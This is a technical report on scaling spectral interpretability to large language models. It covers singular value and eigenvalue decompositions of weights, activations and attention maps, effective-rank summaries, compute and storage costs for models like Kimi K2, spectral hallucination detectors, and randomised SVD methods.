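# Scaling spectral and activation-level interpretability to large language models

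## The matrices, their spectra and their sizes

Spectral interpretability studies trained neural networks by decomposing their matrices into directions and strengths. This report covers large language models, which predict text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Such a model passes vectors, which are lists of numbers, through a long series of matrices. Training sets the entries of these matrices, which are called parameters or weights. A table of fourteen million weights is unreadable, but a decomposition turns it into a list of directions and their strengths, ranked from the direction the matrix amplifies most to those it nearly erases. The strengths make up the matrix's spectrum.

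The mathematics is not new, but it is hard to apply to large models. The number of operations in the textbook algorithms grows with the cube of a matrix's width, and the largest open models now have more than a trillion parameters.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same general design. Each token enters the stack as a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. Each layer computes an update and adds it to this vector, which *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) writes as $h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one place in the network. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, so each new update is smaller relative to the total. A spectrum taken from the stream late in the network therefore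 mostly describes the accumulated total and shows little of the latest layer's update.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own query, key, value and output matrices. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) sets out the usual division: the query and key matrices (the QK circuit) determine which positions a head reads from, and the value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what it moves from there into the residual stream. The OV product $W_V W_O$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, but its rank is at most the head's dimension, because $W_V$ projects down to that dimension. According to *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026), the open model OLMo 2 7B has a width of 4,096 and 32 heads, which leaves 128 dimensions per head. Each of its OV matrices therefore has 16.8 million entries but at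 most 128 non-zero singular values.

The other part of a layer, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) gives its simplest form as $W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}x + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ widens the vector, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate, and $W_{\text{down}}$ brings the vector back to width $d$. Many current models add a third matrix as a gate. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts, and each token uses a few of them.

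Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 is a useful example of the sizes involved. According to the Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), it has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active for any one token. It has 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 64 attention heads. One layer has an ordinary (dense) feed-forward network. Each of the other 60 has 384 experts with an inner width of 2,048, and a token passes through 8 of them plus one shared expert.

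Some newer designs drop the single running sum. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reviews two of them. Hyper-Connections carry several parallel residual streams per token, and Attention Residuals give each layer a learned, content-dependent mixture of the earlier updates. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a released frontier-scale model that uses Attention Residuals. In such models an analyst has to specify which stream or mixture an activation came from, and a joint covariance over $n$ parallel streams has $n^2$ times as many entries as a covariance over one.

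### Four objects

Weight matrices are the easiest object to obtain. They stay fixed once training ends, and an analyst needs only the model file, no text.

To build an activation matrix, the analyst runs $N$ tokens of text through the model, records the $d$-dimensional vector at one chosen place for each token, and stacks the vectors as rows, which gives an $N \times d$ matrix. The activation covariance computed from it is $d \times d$, whatever the value of $N$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how coordinates $i$ and $j$ vary together over the tokens.

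The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and training reduces it. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of parameters, so a model with $P$ parameters has a $P \times P$ Hessian. Its eigenvectors are directions in which the weights can shift, and its eigenvalues are the curvature of the loss along those directions. A small shift away from a minimum raises the loss sharply if the eigenvalue for that direction is large and positive, but has little effect if the eigenvalue is near zero.

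### Singular values and eigenvalues

The singular value decomposition (SVD) applies to any matrix. It writes $W$ as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors and so are the $v_i$. When $W$ multiplies a column vector, each piece measures how much of the input lies along $v_i$, scales that amount by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$. Papers that store tokens as rows swap the roles of $u$ and $v$, a frequent source of confusion when comparing results.

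An eigenvector of a square matrix $A$ is a direction that $A$ only stretches or shrinks, $Av = \lambda v$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor. Covariance matrices and Hessians are symmetric. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular and give a full decomposition $A = Q\Lambda Q^{\top}$ (Ettori, 2026, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*). The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the principal components of the data, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

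These two decompositions meet in the activations. Let $X$ be an activation matrix after the analyst has subtracted the average activation from every row, and let its SVD be $X = USV^{\top}$. Then the covariance is

$$C = \frac{X^{\top}X}{N-1} = V\,\frac{S^2}{N-1}\,V^{\top}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{N-1}.$$

The covariance thus holds the whole spectrum of the activation matrix and all its principal directions. It loses $U$, which records how strongly each token lies along each direction. Some authors, including Ettori, divide by $N$ instead of $N-1$, which makes no practical difference over billions of tokens. If the mean activation is not subtracted, it shows up in the spectrum, often as a large leading eigenvalue unrelated to variation.

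Interpretability researchers often want the singular directions themselves. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes the value-output matrices of the attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and treats each pair of singular vectors as a direction the head reads from and a direction it writes to. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) does something similar for GPT-2 and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and converts the singular vectors into the tokens they most favour. *Beyond Components* (2025) finds that the directions within a single head have separate functions, and that scaling or swapping a few of them changes which gendered pronoun the model predicts. Unlike the directions in a learned dictionary, singular vectors must be perpendicular. Other researchers want to count the dimensions a layer uses or detect trouble early in training. The spectrum alone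 may be enough for those purposes, and researchers usually reduce it to one number.

### Boiling a spectrum down to one number

Four such numbers recur, and the table gives their values for a matrix whose squared singular values are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, treated also as the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of a covariance. These eigenvalues sum to 16, so the shares $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The last column gives the results after adding a hundred eigenvalues of 0.01 each, which raises the total variance by only a sixteenth.

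| Summary | Formula | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | With the tiny tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$ | 16/8 = 2 | 2.13 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$ | 256/86 ≈ 2.98 | 3.36 |
| Spectral entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| Entropy effective rank | $e^{\text{spectral entropy}}$ | 3.67 | 5.57 |

The ordinary rank, which counts the non-zero values, rises from 5 to 105. The stable rank is the ratio of the total to the largest value, so the tail barely changes it. The entropy effective rank rises by half. For any spectrum, the stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the entropy effective rank, which is at most the ordinary rank. All four equal $D$ when $D$ eigenvalues are the same size and the rest are zero.

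Definitions also differ between papers. Borodin and colleagues compute effective rank from the unsquared singular values, which gives 4.59 instead of 3.67 on the five-number spectrum. Effective ranks from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers use the same formula.

Researchers usually measure how many dimensions are in use with the participation ratio or spectral entropy. Jha and Reagen tracked both inside the feed-forward networks of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models with 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters. A few directions held most of the variance before the nonlinear function. The function spread variance into directions that had held very little, and both measures rose sharply. These models are small, and the pattern may or may not hold in the experts of a trillion-parameter model.

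Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, link falling stable rank to failed training runs. In a 5-million-parameter model with a configuration that reliably collapses, the stable rank of the early layers fell sharply around step 20,000, and then the gradients exploded. They explain that a matrix's largest singular value equals its Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries) divided by the square root of its stable rank, so if the norm holds steady while the stable rank falls, the largest singular value must grow. When the top singular directions of neighbouring layers also align, the gains multiply through the depth of the network. An optimizer that periodically resets the singular values to a common size prevented the collapse in four models of up to 3 billion parameters. The researchers present this mechanism as sufficient in the cases they studied and do not claim that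 it explains every failure.

The Kimi Team saw runaway attention scores more often with the Muon optimizer than with the standard Adam family. Weights trained with Muon also had higher effective rank, which the team confirmed on a 16-billion-parameter model, so the results don't fit well with a simple rule that low rank means danger. The team hypothesizes that the scores run away because the largest singular values of the query and key matrices grow. This account and the low-rank one both involve the top singular value, but they disagree about whether danger comes with higher or lower effective rank, so effective rank alone seems to be a poor warning sign.

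Borodin and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models further on mathematics, code and other domains, and found that the singular values stayed almost unchanged while the singular vectors rotated. Putting the original singular values back into the adapted matrices did not alter quality. Computing only the singular values takes less compute than computing the vectors as well, but it would have missed what the extra training did.

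### What it costs, and how big the objects are

A textbook decomposition of an $n \times n$ matrix takes on the order of $n^3$ arithmetic operations. The algorithm first brings the matrix close to diagonal form through about $n$ reflections, each changing up to $n^2$ entries. For a rectangular matrix with $m$ rows and a smaller number $n$ of columns, the number of operations is of order $mn^2$. The constant factor depends on the algorithm and on whether it computes the vectors as well as the values. Doubling the width of a square matrix multiplies its storage by four and the number of operations by eight.

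The sizes below for Kimi K2 are calculated from the dimensions in the technical report and the vocabulary of 160,000 tokens listed on NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct* page.

| Object in Kimi K2 | Shape | Entries | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert matrix | 7,168 × 2,048 | 14.7 million | 29 MB (16-bit) |
| Token embedding matrix | 160,000 × 7,168 | 1.1 billion | 2.3 GB (16-bit) |
| Activations at one site, 3 billion tokens | 3 billion × 7,168 | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 43 TB (16-bit) |
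| Covariance of those activations | 7,168 × 7,168 | 51 million | 0.2 GB (32-bit) |
| Hessian of the whole model | 1.04 trillion × 1.04 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ bytes (32-bit) |

Almost all of the trillion parameters are in the experts. Each expert has three matrices, and the 60 expert layers together contain about 69,000 matrices and 1.02 trillion weights. Any one of these matrices is small enough to fit on a laptop.

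Three billion tokens is a realistic figure for the activation matrix. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations for that many tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the same family. The result was about 33 TB after compression. Recording all 61 layers for the same number of tokens would take about 2.6 petabytes before compression. The covariance matrix at one site is about 200,000 times smaller than the activations there, but computing it still requires processing the same tokens. The covariance matrix for activations inside a single expert is smaller still, at 2,048 × 2,048.

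The Hessian has no comparable shortcut through a smaller matrix. Each row has one entry for every parameter in the model. Even the block for one expert matrix, which leaves out all interactions with the rest of the network, would fill about 860 TB in 32-bit numbers. By the cubic rule, decomposing the whole Hessian would take around 10³⁶ operations. Training Kimi K2 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴, based on the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token and the 15.5 trillion tokens given in its report.

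A bigger model does not necessarily have bigger matrices. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers and 896 experts for K2's successor, but the same width of 7,168, so the covariance at one site of that width still has 51 million entries. The listed dimensions and the parameter total suggest that each expert matrix is 3,584 × 3,072, which would make it smaller than its counterpart in K2, though K3 has far more of them. The Hessian does grow, by about sevenfold, because its size follows the square of the parameter count.

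The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the resources a decomposition needs. It makes decomposing the full Hessian infeasible, but it is of little use for estimating the difficulty of decomposing the covariance or any single expert. The activation matrix is unusual because its 43 TB are a serious burden, while its spectrum fits in a file smaller than many phone apps. For some of these objects, the main difficulty is something other than the decomposition itself.

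## The case for exact decomposition of small, structured matrices

The compute needed to decompose a matrix depends mainly on its shorter side. Many matrices in a transformer have a short side or are products of matrices that do, and attention maps contain so many zeros that an analyst can read off their eigenvalues without any decomposition. Using these facts, an analyst can get answers that are exact up to rounding error, without estimating approximation error or deciding in advance how many directions to keep. On this view, approximate methods are for a few unusually large objects, which most questions about a language model's spectra don't involve.

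### Short texts and the Gram matrix

Suppose an analyst runs a 500-token text through Kimi K2 and records the residual stream at one layer. Stacking the vectors as columns gives a matrix $H$ with $d = 7{,}168$ rows and $T = 500$ columns. The product $HH^{\top}$ is 7,168 × 7,168, but at most 500 of its eigenvalues differ from zero. The product in the other order, $G = H^{\top}H$, is only 500 × 500 and has the same non-zero eigenvalues. Mathematicians call $G$ the Gram matrix, and each of its entries is the dot product of two tokens' vectors. If $H = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, then

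$$G = V\Sigma^2V^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i(G)}, \qquad u_i = \frac{Hv_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The small matrix therefore gives every singular value, and one more multiplication for each gives its direction in the residual stream. Forming $G$ takes on the order of $dT^2$ operations and decomposing it takes on the order of $T^3$, for a total of about 2 × 10⁹ here, compared with 3.7 × 10¹¹ for the 7,168-wide matrix. The squaring loses some precision, so in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding error obscures singular values below roughly a three-thousandth of the largest.

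*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) uses this device to look for hallucinations, statements that are false or unsupported by the available evidence. The D-Score of a text is the number of singular values that are at least $1/\tau$ times the largest, for a fixed $\tau$. Equivalently, it is the number of eigenvalues of the Gram matrix that are at least $\lambda_1/\tau^2$. The detector flags a text if its score exceeds a calibrated level. The idea is that a false claim may conflict with information the model has encoded, and traces of this conflict spread the hidden states over extra directions. The researchers prove that $q$ sufficiently strong conflict directions raise the score by at least $q$ if they are perpendicular to the directions already in use, a condition they acknowledge is an idealisation. Because the score needs only the leading singular values, they computed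 these in their experiments with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, instead of performing the full decomposition.

The score was tested on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated text scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 50% is chance. The score did best with Llama-3-8B, reaching 67.0% on FAVA-Annotation, a set of model outputs with labelled factual errors, against 57.1% for an earlier spectral measure called Hidden Score. On summaries from RAGTruth, where a response has to follow from supplied documents, it reached 61.5% against 55.0%. With the other two models, it reached between 57% and 64% across the two sets. At a threshold that gave about 5% false alarms, it caught at most 18% of the hallucinated texts.

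That is a weak detector, and the figures may overstate its performance, since Raimondi and colleagues report the best-performing layer for each model. Part of the signal may also be text length, because the score cannot exceed the number of tokens and longer texts have more room for errors. The researchers recommend calibrating by length but leave it to future work. The simpler baselines have identical AUROC, accuracy and detection rates for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on FAVA-Annotation. Two different models would hardly produce identical results, so one set is probably a copying error. The Gram matrix still gives the right singular values, whether or not they are related to hallucination.

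### Attention heads as products of thin matrices

A head's query-key product $M = W_QW_K^{\top}$ is $d \times d$, but each factor has only $d_h$ columns, where $d_h$ is the head's dimension. A QR factorisation rewrites such a thin matrix as one with perpendicular unit columns times a small square one. Applying it to both factors gives

$$W_Q = Q_1R_1, \qquad W_K = Q_2R_2, \qquad M = Q_1\,(R_1R_2^{\top})\,Q_2^{\top}.$$

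The matrix in brackets is only $d_h \times d_h$. If its SVD is $A\Sigma B^{\top}$, then

$$M = (Q_1A)\,\Sigma\,(Q_2B)^{\top}.$$

The columns of $Q_1A$ and $Q_2B$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so this is the exact SVD of $M$, computed without forming $M$. This reduces the work from order $d^3$ to order $d\,d_h^2$, a factor of $(d/d_h)^2$, or about a thousand for OLMo 2 7B. The value-output product can be decomposed in the same way. To include biases, *Beyond Components* appends a constant 1 to every input, which adds one row to each query and key factor. In GPT-2 Small, the query-key matrices then have rank 64 and the value-output matrices have rank 65.

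*SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes the full $d \times d$ product in its published algorithm and decomposes it. Working from the thin factors would give the same singular values and the same non-zero directions with far less computation.

Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. For two tokens $\Delta$ positions apart, the query-key product becomes $W_QP_{\Delta}W_K^{\top}$, where $P_{\Delta}$ is a rotation, so a head has a different matrix for every distance. Sanyal and colleagues decompose the matrix for $\Delta = 0$ and use it in place of the rest. The other matrices can also be decomposed exactly. The rotation acts inside the head's $d_h$ dimensions, so the matrix at distance $\Delta$ is $Q_1(R_1P_{\Delta}R_2^{\top})Q_2^{\top}$, and only the small SVD has to be repeated for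 each distance.

### Causal attention maps

The weight matrices of a head are fixed, but its attention map changes with the text. The map is a $T \times T$ matrix $A$, where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and each row sums to 1. A model that generates text from left to right cannot use later tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. $A$ is therefore lower triangular, and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries.

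Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, apply this to a matrix from graph theory called the Laplacian, $L = D - A$. Here $D$ is diagonal, and $d_{jj}$ is the average weight that token $j$ receives from itself and all later tokens. $L$ is triangular as well, so its eigenvalues are $d_{jj} - a_{jj}$. A map for three tokens shows the whole calculation:

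$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = (0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0.3), \qquad \lambda = (-0.3,\ -0.1,\ 0).$$

An analyst needs one pass over the table, about $T^2/2$ additions, where a general eigenvalue routine would take on the order of $T^3$ operations.

The team took the largest eigenvalues from every head in every layer, compressed them to 512 numbers per answer, and trained a simple classifier to separate wrong answers from right ones, using labels from GPT-4o mini. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.843 when trained on the eigenvalues of the raw maps. The Laplacian version was best on five of the six question sets for that model. These scores are much higher than D-Score's, but we can't tell from them which method is better, because the tasks differ and D-Score trains no classifier.

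*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, explains more simply why the method works. It points out that $d_{jj}$, a column average, is what other researchers call a sink score. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that draws a large share of attention while carrying little meaning. Each Laplacian eigenvalue is thus a token's sink score minus the attention the token gives itself. Binkowski and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the sink scores for four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, and report better results than the Laplacian eigenvalues and other attention-based detectors in the vast majority of settings. The spectral theory therefore led to a useful quantity that works at least as well without the theory.

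The shortcut also gives only eigenvalues, which differ from singular values when a matrix is not symmetric, as with attention maps. For example, if the second of two tokens attends only to the first, the map has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), eigenvalues 1 and 0, and singular values $\sqrt{2}$ and 0. An analyst who wants the singular values of a map still has to decompose it.

### Cutting a matrix into columns

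Cutting a wide matrix into vertical strips, or tiles, and decomposing each one separately also reduces the work. For an $m \times n$ matrix with $m$ the shorter side, tiles of width $w < m$ reduce the work from the order of $m^2n$ operations to $mnw$. The feed-forward output matrix in Google's Gemma-2-2B is 2,304 × 9,216, so tiles of 512 columns cut the work by only a factor of 4.5. The tiles rebuild the matrix exactly if the analyst keeps every direction, but output directions from different tiles can overlap, and the tiles' singular values differ from those of the whole matrix.

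Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, favour tiles for a different reason, arguing that they find directions the model uses more heavily on real text. They ran Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text, kept 16,384 tokens, and examined all seven weight matrices in each of the model's 26 layers. They compared the top two directions from each tile with the same number of directions from a whole-matrix SVD. The score is the average share of a matrix's output energy (the output's squared length) that lies along a direction, minus the share along a random direction.

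| Layer | Attention output, tiled | Attention output, whole | Feed-forward output, tiled | Feed-forward output, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.192 | 0.080 | 0.126 | 0.012 |
| 6 | 0.346 | 0.097 | 0.107 | 0.016 |
| 12 | 0.202 | 0.090 | 0.122 | 0.015 |
| 18 | 0.383 | 0.102 | 0.172 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.146 | 0.055 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Tiled SVD scores higher than whole-matrix SVD almost everywhere, but the metric favours tiling. The energy shares of $N$ perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, so their average cannot exceed $1/N$. At the default tile width, the attention output matrix yields 8 directions and the feed-forward output matrix 36, so whole-matrix SVD can score at most 0.125 and 0.028 respectively. If the published scores are averages over directions, the eight whole-matrix directions in layer 18 together capture about 82% of the attention output's energy. The tiled average of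 0.383 is possible only because directions from different tiles largely repeat one another. Whole-matrix SVD is probably the better choice for a compact description of the output.

Manvi and Tajreen report that all 182 matrices passed their test suite, but the thresholds differ by type of matrix, and the software runs trials with several tile widths and keeps the best passing one. Two types of matrix failed in raw form and passed after the researchers replaced them with versions adjusted to the model's behaviour on real text. The first six layers were exempt from the causal check, which tests whether adding a direction to the residual stream shifts the model's predictions as expected. The perfect score is weak evidence because of these rules and because the tests covered only one small model.

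### What exact weight decompositions have found

People were reading meaning directly from singular vectors before any of this work. Manvi and Tajreen cite a 2022 post by Beren Millidge and Sid Black for the finding that singular vectors of attention and feed-forward matrices, when converted into scores over the vocabulary, often pick out recognisable clusters of words, and that researchers can edit these vectors.

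*Beyond Components* tests how many of these directions a task needs. Its method gives every singular direction in GPT-2 Small a weight between 0 and 1, then trains the weights to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many directions as possible. On a task where the model must identify which of two named people receives something, keeping about 9% of the directions reduced accuracy from 0.79 to 0.70, and the reduced model gave the same answer as the full one 77% of the time. On a task where the model must continue with a larger number, the method kept about 5% of the directions and agreement fell to 33%, so it does not always find a small set that preserves the model's predictions.

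The directions that the trained selection keeps are often not the ones with the largest singular values. In one well-studied head, the top direction mainly responds to the first token of the text, the seventh separates names from action words, and the twenty-eighth marks names. Keeping the same number of top directions reproduced the model's predictions much less well than the trained selection did.

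Sanyal and colleagues point out that a query-key direction with a large singular value can have no effect on attention. If every token has the same value along the direction, it adds the same constant to all of a token's attention scores, which doesn't change the weights that the softmax function computes from them. Their importance score therefore multiplies the singular value by a measure of how much real tokens vary along the direction. They removed low-scoring directions from four middle layers of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, and tested it on questions about news articles. The model scored 59.8 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Ranking by singular value alone gave 20.7, even though that rule kept more directions. Deciding which directions matter therefore appears to require data, although the decomposition doesn't, and as few as 100 example texts were enough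 for stable results.

For feed-forward layers, Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, treat one vector of each singular direction as a detector for an input pattern and the other as an effector that produces an output. They report finding the dominant pathways in GPT-2 models orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train an auxiliary network, which is plausible because an SVD requires no training. But a feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each inner coordinate separately, while a singular vector usually mixes many coordinates. The decomposition is therefore exact for each matrix but does not carry through the whole layer.

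A more basic question is whether singular vectors are the units a model works with at all. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, observe that several studies assumed this without sound justification, and try to establish when and why it holds. One difficulty is purely mathematical. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two vectors gives an equally valid SVD, and if they are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can mix the vectors thoroughly. An exact algorithm still returns one precise answer in such cases, but only the plane the two vectors span is meaningful.

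Studies that use exact decompositions can also reach different results. *From Weights to Concepts* reports that further training of CLIP mostly reweights a stable set of directions, whereas Borodin and colleagues found that the singular values of OLMo 2 stayed constant while the singular vectors rotated. The models and the training differ, so both could be right, but the exactness of the decompositions doesn't help settle the question.

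Most of this evidence comes from models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. *Five lines of code expose what your language model really learned* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposes the output layer of a much larger model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B. Miyashita reports that the singular vectors reveal a hierarchy of meanings, and that the method can find glitch tokens (vocabulary entries that make a model misbehave) without running the model. An output layer has one row for each token in the vocabulary, but its shorter side is only the model's width.

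### Sixty-nine thousand experts, and the limits

Kimi K2's roughly 69,000 expert matrices, each 7,168 × 2,048, are a good test of the exact approach. If each takes one second to decompose, a single GPU would need about 19 hours for all of them. The matrices are independent, so eight GPUs would finish in under two and a half hours.

One second per matrix is a cautious assumption. A standard operation count for an SVD that returns both sets of vectors is $6mn^2 + 20n^3$, or about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations for one expert matrix. Finishing in a second therefore requires 0.35 trillion operations per second, and current data-centre GPUs can reach tens of trillions in large 32-bit matrix multiplications. Decompositions run well below that peak because they spend much of their time moving data. Even at ten seconds per matrix, the whole job would take eight GPUs about a day.

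Storing and interpreting the results is harder. All the singular vectors would take up about 5 TB as 32-bit numbers, and there would be about 142 million directions to interpret. Exact decomposition ranks these directions only by singular value, which is a poor guide to function.

Exact decomposition can still work when many matrices are joined together. For example, the matrices through which all the experts in Kimi K2 read from the residual stream (leaving out each expert's gate) would form a matrix with 7,168 rows and about 47 million columns if placed side by side. The Gram trick still reduces this to a 7,168 × 7,168 matrix, which gives the whole spectrum and the singular vectors in the residual stream. Only the other set of singular vectors, each about 47 million entries long, is unwieldy.

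The approach becomes impractical when both sides of the matrix are long. Suppose an analyst wants to know how the inner coordinates of all 384 experts in one layer vary together over billions of tokens. There are 786,432 coordinates and far more tokens, so neither product is small. The covariance matrix alone takes up 2.5 TB in 32-bit numbers, and decomposing it takes several times 10¹⁷ operations. Analysis at this scale needs randomised methods, which compute only the leading part of the spectrum from a much smaller matrix.

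Repetition also limits exact decomposition. Decomposing a finished model once takes only nineteen GPU-hours, but doing so at each of 100,000 training steps would take about 1.9 million. The same arithmetic applies to optimizers that alter singular values during training, and the one that Ren and colleagues built to prevent collapse resets them only periodically. Sampling a few hundred experts every thousand steps would keep the compute low, but could miss changes in the other experts or between samples.

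## The case for randomised and truncated decompositions

An exact SVD of a matrix 7,168 wide returns 7,168 directions, more than an analyst will examine. A truncated decomposition keeps only the $k$ largest singular values and their directions. The case for truncation is that a few hundred leading directions hold what an analyst needs, and that a randomised algorithm can find them with a fraction of the computation. The truncated SVD's spectral-norm error, the largest singular value of the part it leaves out, is $\sigma_{k+1}$, and no other rank-$k$ matrix has a smaller one.

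Measurements of large models give this view some support. In *Metis*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted the singular values of the final feed-forward module in four open models, from Qwen2.5-7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The elbow, where the curve bends most sharply, came after 1.9% to 2.4% of the singular values. For scale, 2.4% is about 172 directions in a matrix whose shorter side is 7,168.

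An elbow is a weak reason to ignore the smaller singular values, though. If a matrix has 172 singular values equal to 10 and 6,996 equal to 2, the elbow is obvious, yet the smaller values account for 62% of the squared Frobenius norm. A rank-172 approximation captures every prominent direction but misses that 62%, so it is adequate for interpreting those directions but not for replacing the matrix.

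### Finding the leading directions with random vectors

Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, set out the standard algorithm. For an $m \times n$ matrix $A$, the analyst chooses a target rank $k$ and a small number $p$ of extra samples, then takes four steps:

1. Draw an $n \times (k+p)$ test matrix $\Omega$ of independent normal random numbers.
2. Compute the sketch $Y = A\Omega$, which has $m$ rows but only $k+p$ columns.
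3. Compute a QR factorisation of $Y$ and keep $Q$, whose perpendicular unit columns span the same space as the columns of $Y$.
4. Form the small matrix $B = Q^{\top}A$, compute its exact SVD $B = \tilde{U}\Sigma V^{\top}$, and set $U = Q\tilde{U}$.

The result is $A \approx U\Sigma V^{\top}$, from which the analyst keeps the first $k$ directions. To see why random vectors work, consider a single column $\omega$ of the test matrix:

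$$A\omega = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}\omega)\,u_i.$$

The numbers $v_i^{\top}\omega$ are independent draws from the same normal distribution, so the average strength of each direction $u_i$ in the sample depends only on $\sigma_i$. Each sample is therefore a random mixture of these directions, weighted towards the leading ones. If $A$ had rank exactly $k$, then $k$ such samples would almost certainly span all of its output directions.

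Real matrices have a tail of smaller singular values, which tilts each sample away from the leading directions. With exactly $k$ samples, an unlucky draw can leave one of these directions poorly covered. The extra $p$ samples, called oversampling, make this unlikely. Halko and colleagues recommend 5 or 10 of them, and show that the chance of exceeding their error bound is at most $6p^{-p}$, about 0.2% for $p=5$. They also bound the expected Frobenius error:

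$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A - QQ^{\top}A\rVert_F \;\le\; \sqrt{1 + \frac{k}{p-1}}\;\Bigl(\sum_{j>k}\sigma_j^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

The last factor is the smallest error any rank-$k$ approximation can have. For $k = 256$ and $p = 32$, the square root is $\sqrt{1 + 256/31} \approx 3.0$, so the expected error is at most about three times the best possible. With 10 extra samples the square root is 5.4, and with 256 it is 1.4.

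A factor of three may guarantee nothing, because the error can never exceed the norm of $A$ itself. The bound is informative only if the first 256 directions hold more than about 89% of the squared norm. Actual errors are often well below the bound, and the analyst can check them with little computation by multiplying $A$ by $r$ fresh random vectors and removing the part of each result that lies in the span of $Q$. Eight times the length of the longest remainder is an upper limit on the spectral-norm error, except with probability $10^{-r}$. If the limit is too high, the analyst draws more samples, for example going from 32 to 64 to 128, so nobody has to guess the right rank in advance.

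### Power iteration for slowly decaying spectra

In the example with 172 singular values of 10 and 6,996 of 2, the tail contributes 62% of a random sample's expected squared length. The sketch is therefore mostly noise from the tail. The remedy is to multiply by $A$ and its transpose several more times:

$$Y = (AA^{\top})^q A\,\Omega.$$

The matrix $(AA^{\top})^qA$ has the same singular vectors as $A$, but its singular values are $\sigma_i^{2q+1}$. One power iteration ($q=1$) turns the values 10 and 2 into 1,000 and 8, and the tail's share of the sketch falls to 0.26%. A second iteration reduces that share to about 0.0004%. The leading directions then dominate the sketch, though their share of the original matrix is unchanged.

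Halko and colleagues give an error bound for a randomised decomposition that draws $2k$ samples. For $k=256$ and a matrix whose shorter side is 7,168, the expected spectral-norm error is at most 31 times $\sigma_{257}$ without power iteration, 3.1 times with one iteration and 2.0 times with two.

In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding error in two power iterations erases directions whose singular values are below about 1/28 of the largest. Randomised subspace iteration prevents this by computing a QR factorisation after every multiplication, which adds little computation. Structured test matrices built from Fourier transforms reduce the first product from order $mnk$ to order $mn\log k$ operations. Halko and colleagues did not know whether this speed-up could be combined with power iteration, which limits its use on slowly decaying spectra.

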